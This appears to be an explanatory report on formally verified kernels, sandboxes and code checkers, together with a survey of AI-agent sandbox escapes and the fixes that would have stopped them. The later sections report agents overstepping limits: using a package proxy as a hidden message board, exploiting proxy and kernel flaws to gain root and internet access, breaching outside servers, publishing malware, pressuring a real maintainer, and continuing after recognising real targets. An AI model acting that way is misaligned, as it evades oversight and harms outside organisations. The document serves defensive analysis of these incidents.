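Many of the assumptions behind seL4 concern the point where software meets hardware. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) removes many of them for xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. xv6 has processes, files and multiprocessor support in 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and its programmers did not design it for verification.

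The theorem covers the compiled kernel byte for byte, so it does not depend on the compiler or a model of C being correct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used an existing formal model of how RISC-V processors fetch and carry out instructions, including how they look up addresses. They added models of shared memory, a disk controller and power failures. Their proof therefore covers the start-up code, the assembly routines and the disk's direct access to memory, all of which the seL4 proofs leave as assumptions. With extensive help from AI agents, they finished in 102 days and found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash the kernel. They also found a processor-model bug that the proof would otherwise have relied on.

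The main theorem describes what a user sees. If someone types `echo hello world`, the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. A stray write or a badly timed interrupt could change that output, so the proof has to exclude every such fault. The proof does not show that the system ever prints anything, because a kernel that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore also ran xv6 to confirm that it responds.

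xv6 also has a sandbox for unverified programs, and the theorem covers it. Whatever program runs there, it cannot corrupt the kernel or change any files except those it received already open. It can print anything on the console until the next restart, because the sandbox permits that.

The proof does not establish noninterference, so one process might still learn another's secrets even if the proof is correct. The seL4 developers have proved confidentiality, but they assume that more of the hardware works correctly. An AI company that wants to protect data from its agents would need both kinds of proof for the same kernel.

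The theorem also assumes a particular order in which one processor's writes become visible to the others. The RISC-V standard allows chips to reorder writes more freely, and the theorem would not apply to a chip that did so, even if the chip complied with the standard.

### Why C++ is harder

These proofs cover C, Rust and machine code, but some of the software around agents is written in C++, including the network proxy Envoy. NOVA is a small hypervisor written in C++. BedRock Systems, which built products on it, developed a logic called BRiCk for proving properties of C++ programs in Rocq. A logic for C++ has to describe a much larger language than C, in which a short line can run a lot of code that the reader does not see.

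Consider a function that creates a buffer, copies a guest's data into it and returns:

```cpp
{
  Buffer b(4096);
  copy(b, data, len);
}
```

The first line inside the braces runs a *constructor*, which may reserve memory. The closing brace runs a *destructor*, which may release it. In C, the programmer would normally write the release as a visible call. If `copy` saves a pointer to the buffer, that pointer refers to released memory once the program reaches the closing brace. The proof has to track when each object's lifetime begins and ends, including objects that contain other objects and objects whose constructors have not finished.

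An *exception* adds more paths through the code that the proof has to cover. If `copy` throws one, the program leaves the block early and runs the destructors on its way out. C++ also has dynamic dispatch, so a call such as `device->read()` may reach different functions depending on the type of the device, and the engineer has to prove that each of them behaves acceptably. Templates let the compiler produce many versions of a function from one piece of source code, and a proof about the version for 32-bit numbers may not hold for the 64-bit one.

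Programmers can avoid some of these features, as AWS did with Rust, and kernel developers often turn exceptions off anyway. Avoiding features works for new code but not for an existing program that uses the whole language. Engineers could instead prove theorems about the compiled program, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did. The machine code contains every constructor and destructor call explicitly, so the rules of C++ no longer matter. But xv6 compiles to only 8,725 instructions, and a large network proxy has far more. An engineer would also still need to understand the proxy's C++ source to find the right invariants.

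### Verified components and AI companies

An AI company could already be relying on a verified component without having chosen one. The Nitro Isolation Engine is always on for Graviton5 customers, so any company that runs agents on those servers depends on it. AWS's launch announcements do not name an AI laboratory that does. Anthropic's gVisor containers and OpenAI's planned virtual-machine sandboxes could run on either an ordinary hypervisor or a verified one, so they do not show whether either company relies on a verified one. Anthropic has also reported flaws in unverified parts of seL4 to the kernel's developers, which suggests that it has studied seL4 but does not show that it runs agents on it.

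seL4 may become easier to use for this purpose. A company called Neutrality is building Atoll, a cloud-hosting platform based on seL4 that it intends to come with a proof of isolation between customers' workloads. seL4 already runs in electric cars made by NIO and in national security systems.

An AI company that rented such a server would gain more protection by giving each agent its own virtual machine. If it put 500 agents in containers inside one virtual machine on a Graviton5 server, the Isolation Engine would separate that virtual machine from those of other AWS customers. But the agents would share one unverified Linux kernel, and a bug in it could let one agent take control of the other 499. With separate virtual machines, the theorems would apply between the agents as well.

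## Proofs about the checkers that admit untrusted code

Kernels and hypervisors use the processor's memory tables to keep programs apart, and switching from one program to another takes time. *Software fault isolation* (SFI) avoids the switch by running untrusted machine code inside the process of the program that needs it. Before the code runs, a checker reads it and rejects it if any instruction could reach memory outside its assigned region. The checker can be far smaller than a kernel, so it is much easier to verify.

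### Forcing an address into the region

Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), a system for 64-bit Arm processors, gives each untrusted program a 4 GiB region. The region starts at a multiple of 4 GiB, so the lower 32 bits of its starting address are zero. Register `x21` always holds that address, and LFI reserves `x18` for addresses that the program is about to use.

Suppose an ordinary compiler produces this instruction, which loads a value from the address in `x5`:

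```
ldur x2, [x5]
```

The checker rejects it because `x5` could point anywhere. LFI's own tools therefore rewrite it as two instructions:

```
add  x18, x21, w5, uxtw
ldur x2, [x18]
```

The first takes the lower 32 bits of `x5`, which Arm calls `w5`, and adds them to the region's starting address. If the region starts at 0x700000000 and `x5` holds 0x700001000, then `x18` receives that same address and the load works as intended. If `x5` instead holds 0x900001000, which belongs to the host program, `x18` still receives 0x700001000. The untrusted program reads the wrong value and may misbehave, but it can't read the host's memory.

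The checker mainly has to confirm that no instruction writes to `x21`, that only an `add` of this form writes to `x18`, and that loads and stores take their addresses from `x18`. An eight-byte load from the last byte of the region would still read seven bytes past the end. LFI therefore leaves 4 GiB of addresses unmapped on either side, and the processor stops any program that tries to access them.

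An attacker who controlled the compiler and the rewriting tools would gain nothing, because the checker examines their output. But a mistake in the checker can let a program escape the sandbox. Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, report that earlier versions of LFI permitted instructions that changed registers in ways its developers hadn't expected. If one of those registers were `x21`, the program could move its region over the host's memory.

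### The first proofs, for x86

Checking is harder on x86 processors, whose instructions vary in length and can start at any byte. An instruction may contain a four-byte constant that the programmer chose, and those bytes may also form a valid instruction, such as a system call. If the program jumps into the middle of the first instruction, it will run the hidden one, which a checker that decodes instructions in order from the start would miss.

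A tool called PittSFIeld solves this by dividing code into 16-byte chunks. No instruction may cross a chunk boundary, and computed jumps may land only at the start of a chunk. An instruction that makes an address safe must be in the same chunk as the instruction that uses it, so a jump cannot skip the first and reach the second. *A Machine-Checked Safety Proof for a CISC-Compatible SFI Technique* (McCamant, 2006) uses the proof assistant ACL2 to prove that a program approved by the checker never performs an unsafe operation. The proof supports the technique more than the tool, because it covers a simplified model with about a dozen forms of instruction and 256 bytes of code, whereas the real tool allowed 16 megabytes.

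Google later put the idea into its Chrome browser as Native Client, which ran machine code from websites. Its checker was a C program of about 600 statements, and entrants in a Google contest found exploitable bugs in early versions. *RockSalt* (Morrisett, Tan and colleagues, 2012) describes a replacement whose core is about 80 lines in the proof assistant Coq. The new checker recognises permitted instructions using tables that a formally verified program generates from a description of the x86 instruction set.

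An earlier verified system for Arm constructed a proof for each program, which took about two and a half hours for 300 instructions. Morrisett and colleagues proved their checker correct once, and it then checked about a million instructions a second. On one large program it took 0.24 seconds, compared with 0.90 for Google's checker.

However, the checker was translated from Coq into C by hand so that it would fit into Native Client, and the proof does not cover the translation. In tests on more than 2,000 small programs, the C version always agreed with Google's checker.

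The proof also depends on a model of x86 that the team had to write themselves. They compared the model with a real processor on more than ten million instructions, but missed a wrong bit in a rare form of one instruction. They found it only when they failed to prove that no two instructions share an encoding. *SaltShaker*, a tool from the research group uwplse, later compared over 15,000 instruction variants with an independent specification and found seven more bugs in the model, which the developers fixed. A bug in the model doesn't necessarily make the checker unsafe, but it means the theorem was partly about behavior that real processors don't have. Later changes to the x86 model broke the proof, according to Tan's code repository, *CPUmodels*.

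### Checking every Arm instruction

Sotoudeh and Yedidia verified LFI without a hand-written model or a hand translation. Their method works because LFI's checker is *stateless*, meaning that it accepts or rejects each instruction on its own. A program may therefore contain any permitted instructions in any order. It can even jump straight to the load in the example above, because `x18` already holds a harmless address.

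Every Arm instruction is 32 bits long, so there are about 4.3 billion possible instructions. Sotoudeh and Yedidia ran the checker on all of them and kept the ones it accepted. They then had to show that each accepted instruction preserves an invariant of about 20 lines. Under this invariant, `x21` must hold the region's starting address, and `x18` and the stack pointer must stay within 128 MiB of the region. The next instruction must come from inside the region. The register that normally holds return addresses must point into the region or to one of three entry points of the *runtime*, the host code that handles the program's requests.

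They took the meaning of each instruction from Arm's formal specification of its processors. The tool ASLP reduces the specification to a short description of what one instruction does. Their own software turns that description into a formula and uses the SMT solver Yices2 to check whether the instruction, starting from a state that satisfies the invariant, could either successfully access memory outside the region or break the invariant without ending the program. If the solver finds no such case for any accepted instruction, the guarantee follows by the same induction that Moon and Varshney used for an agent's actions.

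The work took about 20 hours on a machine with 160 processor cores, and another 20 hours for a version of LFI that packs its regions more tightly. Sotoudeh and Yedidia found no bugs in the checker, but they found gaps in LFI's written specification, including one about what must surround the first and last regions in memory.

A write may span an unmapped byte and a byte of the host's memory, and Arm does not always guarantee that the processor will detect the unmapped byte before it changes the host's byte. The proof therefore shows that the program stays confined even if the processor always changes the host's byte first.

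Other parts remain assumptions. ASLP failed on atomic instructions, which let threads update shared memory safely, so Sotoudeh and Yedidia removed the part of Arm's specification that caused the failure. This seems reasonable, because the invariant is only about registers, and each thread has its own. They also assume that the runtime sets up memory correctly and handles every request safely. This is a large assumption for an AI agent, because the runtime opens files and sends network packets. A flaw in it could let an agent escape even if the agent's code contained no forbidden instructions.

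LFI also supports x86, but the proof doesn't cover it. On x86 the checker has to recognise sequences of instructions, and there are too many to try one by one.

### WebAssembly and the compiler

WebAssembly is a portable format for programs that run in browsers and on some servers. A WebAssembly program can refer only to positions in its own memory, not to machine addresses. A compiler translates each position into an address when it produces machine code. Everyone who runs the program therefore has to trust the compiler to enforce the sandbox.

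A small error in translation can let a program escape its sandbox. Memory positions are normally 32-bit numbers and can't go beyond 4 GiB, so the engine can set aside that much address space and leave out the bounds checks. Suppose a program multiplies 1,073,741,824 by eight and uses the result as a position. In 32 bits the product wraps round to zero, so the program should read from the start of its memory. The compiler Cranelift once widened the number to 64 bits before the multiplication instead of after it, so the machine code read from eight gigabytes further on. The flaw let programs read and write memory between 6 and 34 gigabytes away from their own.

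Cranelift, written in Rust, is the main compiler in Wasmtime, a leading WebAssembly engine. The flaw was in *instruction selection*, the stage that chooses machine instructions for each operation. *Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics* (McLoughlin, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes Arrival, a tool built to verify that stage for Arm processors.

Cranelift's developers write instruction selection as rules, and translating one operation may take a chain of ten or more. Arrival combines the rules in a chain and uses an SMT solver to check whether the resulting instructions always do what the original operation should. For a load, it compares the address and size before and after translation, the details that matter most for the sandbox. The rules would allow more than 487 million combinations if unrestricted. McLoughlin and colleagues divided them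 into manageable groups and proved 10,807 paths correct, covering nearly all the instructions needed for the first version of WebAssembly.

They also found a bug in a rule that an earlier tool, Crocus, had supposedly verified. Dividing −128 by −1 gives 128, which doesn't fit in a signed 8-bit number, so the program should stop. Cranelift tested for −128 by subtracting one and looking for an overflow, but it did the subtraction in 32 bits, where −129 fits easily. The program carried on with a wrong answer. Crocus missed this because its users had described the faulty step by hand, and they described what the step was supposed to do. Arrival worked out what it actually did from Arm's specification. (The bug did not endanger WebAssembly programs, which have no 8-bit arithmetic.)

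These proofs don't cover Cranelift's other stages or Wasmtime's runtime, and they apply only to the version of the rules that the researchers checked. *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories*, from the Bytecode Alliance, disclosed 11 vulnerabilities that Wasmtime's developers had found with language models in three weeks. Two were critical sandbox escapes, one of them in the Cranelift rules for Arm that researchers had verified. A change in Wasmtime 32.0.0 had introduced that bug, and nobody had updated the formal model to match. When the developers updated the model, the verification tool reported the bug.

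GitLab's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026) explains that the faulty code calculated an address in two different ways, checked one result against the bounds, and then used the other. JuliaLang's advisory, *Wasmtime*, adds that the bug affected only programs with 64-bit memories, and only if the host had switched off Wasmtime's default protections against Spectre attacks.

The proof failed exactly where it should have, which is good evidence for the method. But the result does little to support the claim that Cranelift "has been formally verified", which the Bytecode Alliance had included in its list of existing safeguards. The developers now plan to run the verification on every change to the rules, but that would have prevented only one or two of the 11 vulnerabilities. Four were in Winch, Wasmtime's newer compiler, and three were in code that passes text between WebAssembly components.

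Another approach is to check the machine code the compiler produces, as SFI does, and let the compiler change freely. *Constant-Time Wasmtime, for Real This Time* (2023) does this because Wasmtime and Cranelift together have about 750,000 lines of constantly changing code. Its checker has about 1,200 lines, though it also relies on Ghidra, a large program for analysing machine code. It looks for secrets that could affect a program's timing and does not establish memory isolation, which another checker, VeriWasm, covers. Such a checker doesn't need a new model each time the compiler changes, and it could have rejected the April bug's mismatched addresses if it supported 64-bit memories. Sotoudeh and Yedidia also mention vWasm, a WebAssembly compiler with its own proof, and WaVe, a verified runtime.

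### The checker inside Linux

The Linux kernel has a checker of this kind. Programmers can extend the kernel with small programs in a format called eBPF, for example to filter network packets. These programs run with the kernel's privileges, so before the kernel accepts one, a C component called the eBPF verifier must establish that the program will finish and stay within its permitted memory. A program that the verifier wrongly accepts can corrupt the kernel.

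To decide whether an array access is safe, the verifier tracks the values that each register could hold. It keeps a lower bound, an upper bound and a *tristate number*, which marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. Suppose a register holds either 0 or 1, and the program adds 1. The result is 1 or 2, in binary 01 or 10, so both bits are unknown. The tristate number allows anything from 0 to 3, which is broader than necessary but safe. If the verifier ignored the carry, it would mark only the last bit as unknown and conclude that the result is at most 1. It would then let the program use the result to index a two-element array, and a run that produced 2 would read past the end.

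This part of the verifier, called the *range analysis*, is *sound* if it never leaves out a value that the register could hold. Vishwanathan and colleagues proved that the kernel's methods for adding and subtracting tristate numbers are sound and as precise as possible, according to *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026). Their machine-checked proofs cover numbers up to a fixed width, and they proved the general case on paper. They also designed a better multiplication method and proved it sound. The kernel used it until Linux 6.18, when a newer method replaced it.

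Those proofs cover the methods, but the C code that implements them could still contain mistakes. Bhat and colleagues built an automatic tool that checks the C code of the range analysis against a specification, as *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes. Researchers have found bugs in the range analysis and used formal methods to correct them. But the 2024 survey found no proof of the whole verifier, which is large and changes with every kernel release. The kernel also translates accepted programs into machine code, and an error in that translation could make a correctly checked program unsafe. Nelson and colleagues have applied automatic proofs to that step.

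Problems with the ranges still occur. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) cites a warning from a test version of Linux 6.19, in which the verifier's sanity check found invalid bounds for a register. The bounds may contradict each other because no run can take the path being checked, so the warning does not necessarily mean that the verifier would accept a dangerous program.

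The verifier also rejects many safe programs because its ranges are too crude. Two research projects try to fix this by letting a program come with a proof that it is safe, which a second checker in the kernel examines. *Keel* (2026) reports 13 previously unknown bugs in this proof-checking code, some of which could make the kernel accept unsafe programs. The bugs were in the experimental checker, not in the range analysis that every Linux system uses. The researchers found them while trying to specify formally what the code should do, then wrote a replacement in the proof assistant Lean and verified it.

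A sandbox for AI agents can avoid most of this risk by blocking the system call that loads eBPF programs, since few agents need it.

### Use in AI products

The AI products discussed earlier use other sandbox designs, such as gVisor and Firecracker. Cranelift's developers report that companies use the compiler in production to run untrusted code, but this does not show that any of it comes from an AI model. LFI is newer, and in 2025 its developers were still working to bring it into production.

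These checkers are hard to use with general-purpose agents. To run the Python script that summarised a spreadsheet, an engineer would first have to compile the Python interpreter for LFI or WebAssembly. If the charting library that the script downloads contains ordinary compiled C code, the LFI checker will almost certainly reject it until someone recompiles it too. A virtual machine runs the interpreter and the library unchanged. The checkers are better suited to an agent that writes short, self-contained programs that need little from the runtime.

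## How AI agents have got out, and which escapes a proof would have stopped

Kernels, hypervisors and code checkers protect the boundary between an agent's code and the machine that runs it. In 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which their agents reached systems they had no permission to access, and most of those agents did not need to break that boundary. Several found an internet connection that engineers had left open by mistake. OpenAI's agents went through a service that their sandbox allowed them to use. Only one published report identifies a flaw in C code that agents exploited, and by then other agents at the same company had been reaching the internet for weeks.

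### The escape that Anthropic requested

The first case to attract wide attention was a test that Anthropic described in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave an early version of the model a secured computer that could reach only a few chosen services. A simulated user told the model to escape and message the researcher in charge. The model built a multi-step exploit, gained broad internet access and sent the message. Then, without being asked, it posted details of the exploit on public websites.

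Some accounts did not make clear that the model had been told to escape. The Next Web (2026) reported that the model broke out and then emailed a researcher to announce it, so readers could easily think it did both on its own initiative. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, correctly records that the model was instructed to get past the network restrictions and contact the researcher. The instructions matter for judging the model's motives, but the sandbox should have contained the model with or without them.

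Anthropic has not published the flaw, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a proof would have helped. The exploit may have gone through one of the few services the computer could already reach, or it may have used a fault in the filter or in the kernel. Blain's suggestion of an integer overflow is one guess among several.

### Out through the package proxy

OpenAI has published far more about its own case. Its agents got out through a package mirror, JFrog's Artifactory, which JFrog describes as Java-based. Java checks array bounds and manages memory itself. The standard Java runtime is written in C++, but none of the flaws OpenAI describes was in the runtime, so a proof about C or C++ code would not have covered them.

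On 8 May, two months before the attack that made the news, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files on Google Drive, according to OpenAI. The agent had no internet access, so it tried to make Artifactory fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file behind in Artifactory. Four days later, another agent deliberately left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential that let them write as well as read, so they did not need to exploit a flaw to do this.

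By 26 May, agents had found a *server-side request forgery* flaw that got them onto the internet. Such a flaw lets an outsider make a service send a request to an address the outsider chooses. On 26 June, a second flaw gave them administrator rights, because Artifactory accepted a token with an invalid signature and returned a valid one.

A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to a test using ExploitGym, the benchmark of real vulnerabilities, and advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached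 the internet again through a different flaw.

On 9 July, an agent obtained root access (full administrative control) in the virtual machine around its sandbox. OpenAI does not explain how. A second agent did the same that night and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then connected through Artifactory. The network controls worked as designed even after the agent had taken control of the virtual machine, but that design allowed traffic to Artifactory, which could reach the internet.

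The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym tasks and guessed that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, might have them. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers by combining flaws in the company's systems with credentials that users had accidentally exposed. One flaw was a memory error that returned data from beyond the end of a block. Another let agents run commands because a template language evaluated untrusted expressions without a sandbox.

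Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' conduct for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) confirms that the flaws were previously unknown and reports that the whole chain of events took three million GPU hours. Few human attackers could afford to search on that scale.

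### What a proof about the proxy would need to state

The flaw that allowed forged requests and the faulty signature check were errors of logic, as were two further flaws that the agents found in July. In one, Artifactory processed a package's contents before checking that they were safe, which allowed the package to run code. In the other, two parts of the program interpreted the same request differently, and Artifactory stored an untrusted file under a trusted name. A version of Artifactory written in C, with a complete proof of memory safety, could still have had all four flaws.

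A proof of functional correctness would rule out these flaws if the specification required the right things, for example that Artifactory grants administrator rights only to someone who presents a valid signature and contacts only the registries on a list. Proving this for a large commercial product would be a huge task. But an agent that needs to install packages uses only a small part of the product. A proxy that accepts a package name, looks it up in a fixed list and returns the file would be small enough to verify.

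Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI went further and told The Stack, a technology news site, that the agents did not need a caching proxy. That seems right for many of the ExploitGym tasks, because engineers could have copied the necessary packages onto a read-only disk beforehand. It is less convincing for agents in training, which may need packages that nobody anticipated. OpenAI gave that need as its reason for providing the service, but has since removed Artifactory from the environment.

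The message board is a separate problem because it began without any flaw in the software. Noninterference between agents would have ruled it out. An attempt to prove that property for two of OpenAI's agents and the service they shared would have failed immediately, because either agent could write a file that the other could read.

Even read-only access may let agents communicate with each other. If a proxy fetches a package from the internet the first time anyone requests it and stores a copy, later requests will be faster. An agent could tell from the delay whether another agent had already requested the package, so two agents that had agreed on a code could slowly exchange messages. Copying all the packages in advance would close this channel too.

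Behavioural safeguards might also have stopped the attack, but the tests ran without most of them. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software that accompany its products, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It also calculates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These are the company's own estimates, made with hindsight. The alert in June reached staff, but they let the test continue.

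### The kernel flaw of 19 July

Six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents at OpenAI exploited a flaw in the Linux kernel's C code. They noticed that the machine running one of the Artifactory containers had a kernel with a recently published vulnerability, CVE-2026-53362. They downloaded an exploit, adapted it to the machine and gained root access outside the container. From there they could move to other machines in the same environment.

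OSG (2026), a consortium that supports research computing, says in its security notice that the kernel's code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol, miscalculates a length and so lets an attacker overwrite kernel memory. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* says the flaw allows data to be written past the end of a block of memory that holds network data. An independent researcher submitted a demonstration on 4 July, and a matching flaw in the older IPv4 code followed on 16 July.

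This mistake is very close to the faulty length check in the invented network card. An engineer could not have completed a proof of memory safety for the IPv6 code without fixing the calculation. A solver search for wrapped arithmetic might have missed the mistake, because a length can be wrong without any number overflowing, and neither notice specifies whether one overflowed here. On seL4, which keeps network code out of the kernel, the same mistake would not have given the attacker control of the whole machine.

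Much simpler measures might also have worked. OSG notes that an attacker must be able to create network namespaces, which are separate views of the network, and that Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 gives ordinary users this ability by default. Most agents don't need this ability. A patched kernel would have stopped the exploit too. If each container had run in its own virtual machine, the agents would have taken over only a guest kernel. On 20 July, OpenAI began to require small virtual machines for all workloads in that environment.

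According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has added the kernel flaw and one of the JFrog flaws to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. The attack on Hugging Face did not use the kernel flaw, so a fully verified Linux kernel would have limited the damage inside OpenAI but would not have prevented that attack.

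### Tests left connected to the internet

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, in three incidents, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. All six used test environments from Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

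In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that its target was real but carried on. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

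The models attacked the organisations over a network connection they had from the start, without breaking out of anything. They got in through weak passwords and other basic openings. A verified kernel and hypervisor would not have stopped the attacks, because both would have delivered the models' packets correctly.

Meta and Google report similar causes. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, said that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access during a cybersecurity test. The model exploited a vulnerability in an outside service and changed a company's internal systems. Meta stressed that the incident was not a sandbox escape. Google also traced its incident to a misconfigured test environment left online.

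Cross (2026) writes in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each escaped test environments between July and August. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, however, and only OpenAI's agents escaped. Whether an agent escaped matters because a company that blames its sandbox software for an open connection will repair the wrong thing.

Trying to open a web page from inside the test machine would have revealed Anthropic's fault in a few seconds. This is a rare case where one ordinary test is more worthwhile than any proof. But the same test would have misled OpenAI, because a direct connection from its sandbox would have failed, as intended, while the route through Artifactory stayed open. To find that route, an engineer has to consider every service the sandbox can reach and what those services can reach in turn.

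### When the internet is part of the test

In other cases the developer or tester deliberately gave the agent internet access. Cross reports that in a UK AISI study of this kind, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes two later disclosures from Anthropic. On 23 October, the company reported that Mythos 5, during a UK AISI test over the summer, had tried to get malware into a software project on GitHub. The model created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who was a real person, although its assigned target was a simulated network. Anthropic found it very hard to dissuade the model, even after telling it that real people were involved.

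The other disclosure, on 9 October, concerned a much less capable model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site's spam filter caught the message, so the police never received it. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* adds that a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

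OpenAI widened its review of its agents' internet use in September. It found that agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways, although it saw no evidence of a break-in. By late that month it had notified more than 100 organisations that their systems might have been affected. Some of the agents had got past access controls, and others had turned public wiki pages into message boards. The cases probably have several causes, and OpenAI has not finished its review.

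According to the Press Trust of India, on 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's DNS filtering and asked an outside chatbot a question. DNS translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and a DNS filter blocks lookups of forbidden names. The published account doesn't establish whether the filter had a bug or its rules had a gap. Either way, a DNS filter is a weak barrier unless a firewall also restricts which addresses a program may contact, because a program that already has an address doesn't need to look up the name.

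| Event (2026) | Kind of flaw | Component | Would a proof about C or C++ code have covered it? | What else would have? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview test, disclosed in April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI message board, from May | Excessive permission to write | Settings of the package proxy | No | Read-only access, or an analysis of the permissions |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet, May to July | Forged requests and faulty checks | Artifactory (Java) | No | A much simpler proxy with its own proof, or packages copied in advance |
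| OpenAI agents gain root in a virtual machine, 9 July | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; separate network controls blocked the direct route out |
| OpenAI agents gain root on a worker machine, 19 July | Wrong length, leading to a write out of bounds | Linux kernel (C) | Yes, a proof of memory safety | A patched kernel, fewer privileges or a separate virtual machine |
| Anthropic's three incidents, from April | Open internet connection | Network settings of the test environment | No | A connection test, or an analysis of the network settings |
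| Meta and Google incidents | Open internet connection | Network settings of the test environment | No | The same checks |
| UK AISI runs, including Mythos 5 on GitHub | None in the sandbox; access was deliberate | None | No | Narrower access, or monitoring that can stop a run |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip, 18 July | None in the sandbox; access was deliberate | None | No | A rule against submitting forms |
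| OpenAI agent passes the DNS filter, 20 September | Unknown | DNS filtering | Unknown | A firewall that lists permitted addresses, for direct connections |

### Will agents turn to the kernel?

The simplest reading of this record is that AI companies have a configuration problem. They gave agents connections, credentials and services that the agents didn't need, which better kernels would not have prevented. An AI company with a limited budget should therefore check its settings first.

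A benchmark from the spring, SandboxEscapeBench, supports this reading. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) gave models a command line inside a deliberately weakened container and told them to read a secret outside it. The container and the secret were both inside a second sandbox with no known flaws, so a successful escape did no harm. The benchmark has 18 scenarios, all based on known kinds of flaw. UK AISI groups them into three layers: the software that manages containers, the software that runs them and the kernel.

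Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that leading models escaped from containers when the container had too many privileges, could write to the host's files or could send commands to the program that manages containers. All three are configuration mistakes. In March, the models did not solve the kernel-level scenarios.

According to Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped from ordinary Docker containers in roughly half of all attempts. Edera, which sells a stronger form of isolation, reran the scenarios on its own product and reports no escapes from a properly configured deployment. This is useful evidence that stronger isolation blocks these escape routes, but it comes from the vendor and covers only flaws that defenders already know about. It also excludes misconfiguration, the kind of mistake that the models exploited most successfully.

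The other reading is that agents used open connections and weak proxies because those were the easiest routes, and will turn to kernels and hypervisors once companies close those routes. OpenAI's figures fit this. The 22% of its ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also became more likely to use the board the longer they worked. They mostly looked for another way when the expected one was blocked, and there is little reason to think they would avoid attacking the kernel. OpenAI also found that some training runs had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and that this probing became more common as training went on.

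The events of 19 July are the strongest evidence for this second reading. Four months after models failed the kernel scenarios in SandboxEscapeBench, agents used a kernel flaw on a real machine, though nobody had set them that task. The comparison is imperfect because the July agents ran on newer models, some of them trained for persistence, and started from someone else's exploit. But an agent doesn't have to discover a flaw if a public one still works on its machine, and only 15 days had passed since the first demonstration.

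Kernel flaws are also common enough to remain a concern. Copy Fail, the Linux flaw that Moon and Varshney cite, went unfixed for nearly a decade. The IPv6 flaw had a counterpart in the IPv4 code, which was found within two weeks. Programmers and fuzzers had examined this code for years. Any such flaw could let an agent escape from a plain container, and a company that relies on these containers cannot know how many flaws remain.

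The public record probably also understates low-level flaws. Anthropic found its incidents only when it went looking for them, and the two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. A kernel exploit can be harder to detect than an open connection, which shows up clearly in a transcript, because the exploit can give an agent control of the machine that keeps the logs. The table contains three unknowns, any of which could involve C code.

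Both readings support fixing settings first and verifying the kernel next. Bad settings account for most known incidents and take little effort to correct. The kernel matters more as other escape routes are closed, and proofs take years, so a company that waits until agents regularly exploit kernel flaws will start its proof too late.

### Proofs about settings and permissions

Automated reasoning can also help with the first job. An access policy is far easier for a solver to analyze than a kernel, because it is short and has no loops or pointers. Amazon Web Services has for years used a tool called Zelkova, which translates a customer's access policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. To check whether the policy is too permissive, Zelkova uses an SMT solver to look for a request that the policy allows but a stricter policy would refuse.

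The message board makes a good example. Suppose an engineer had written these two rules, in an invented notation, for a store of software packages:

```
allow  agents  package:*       store/*
deny   agents  package:Delete  store/*
```

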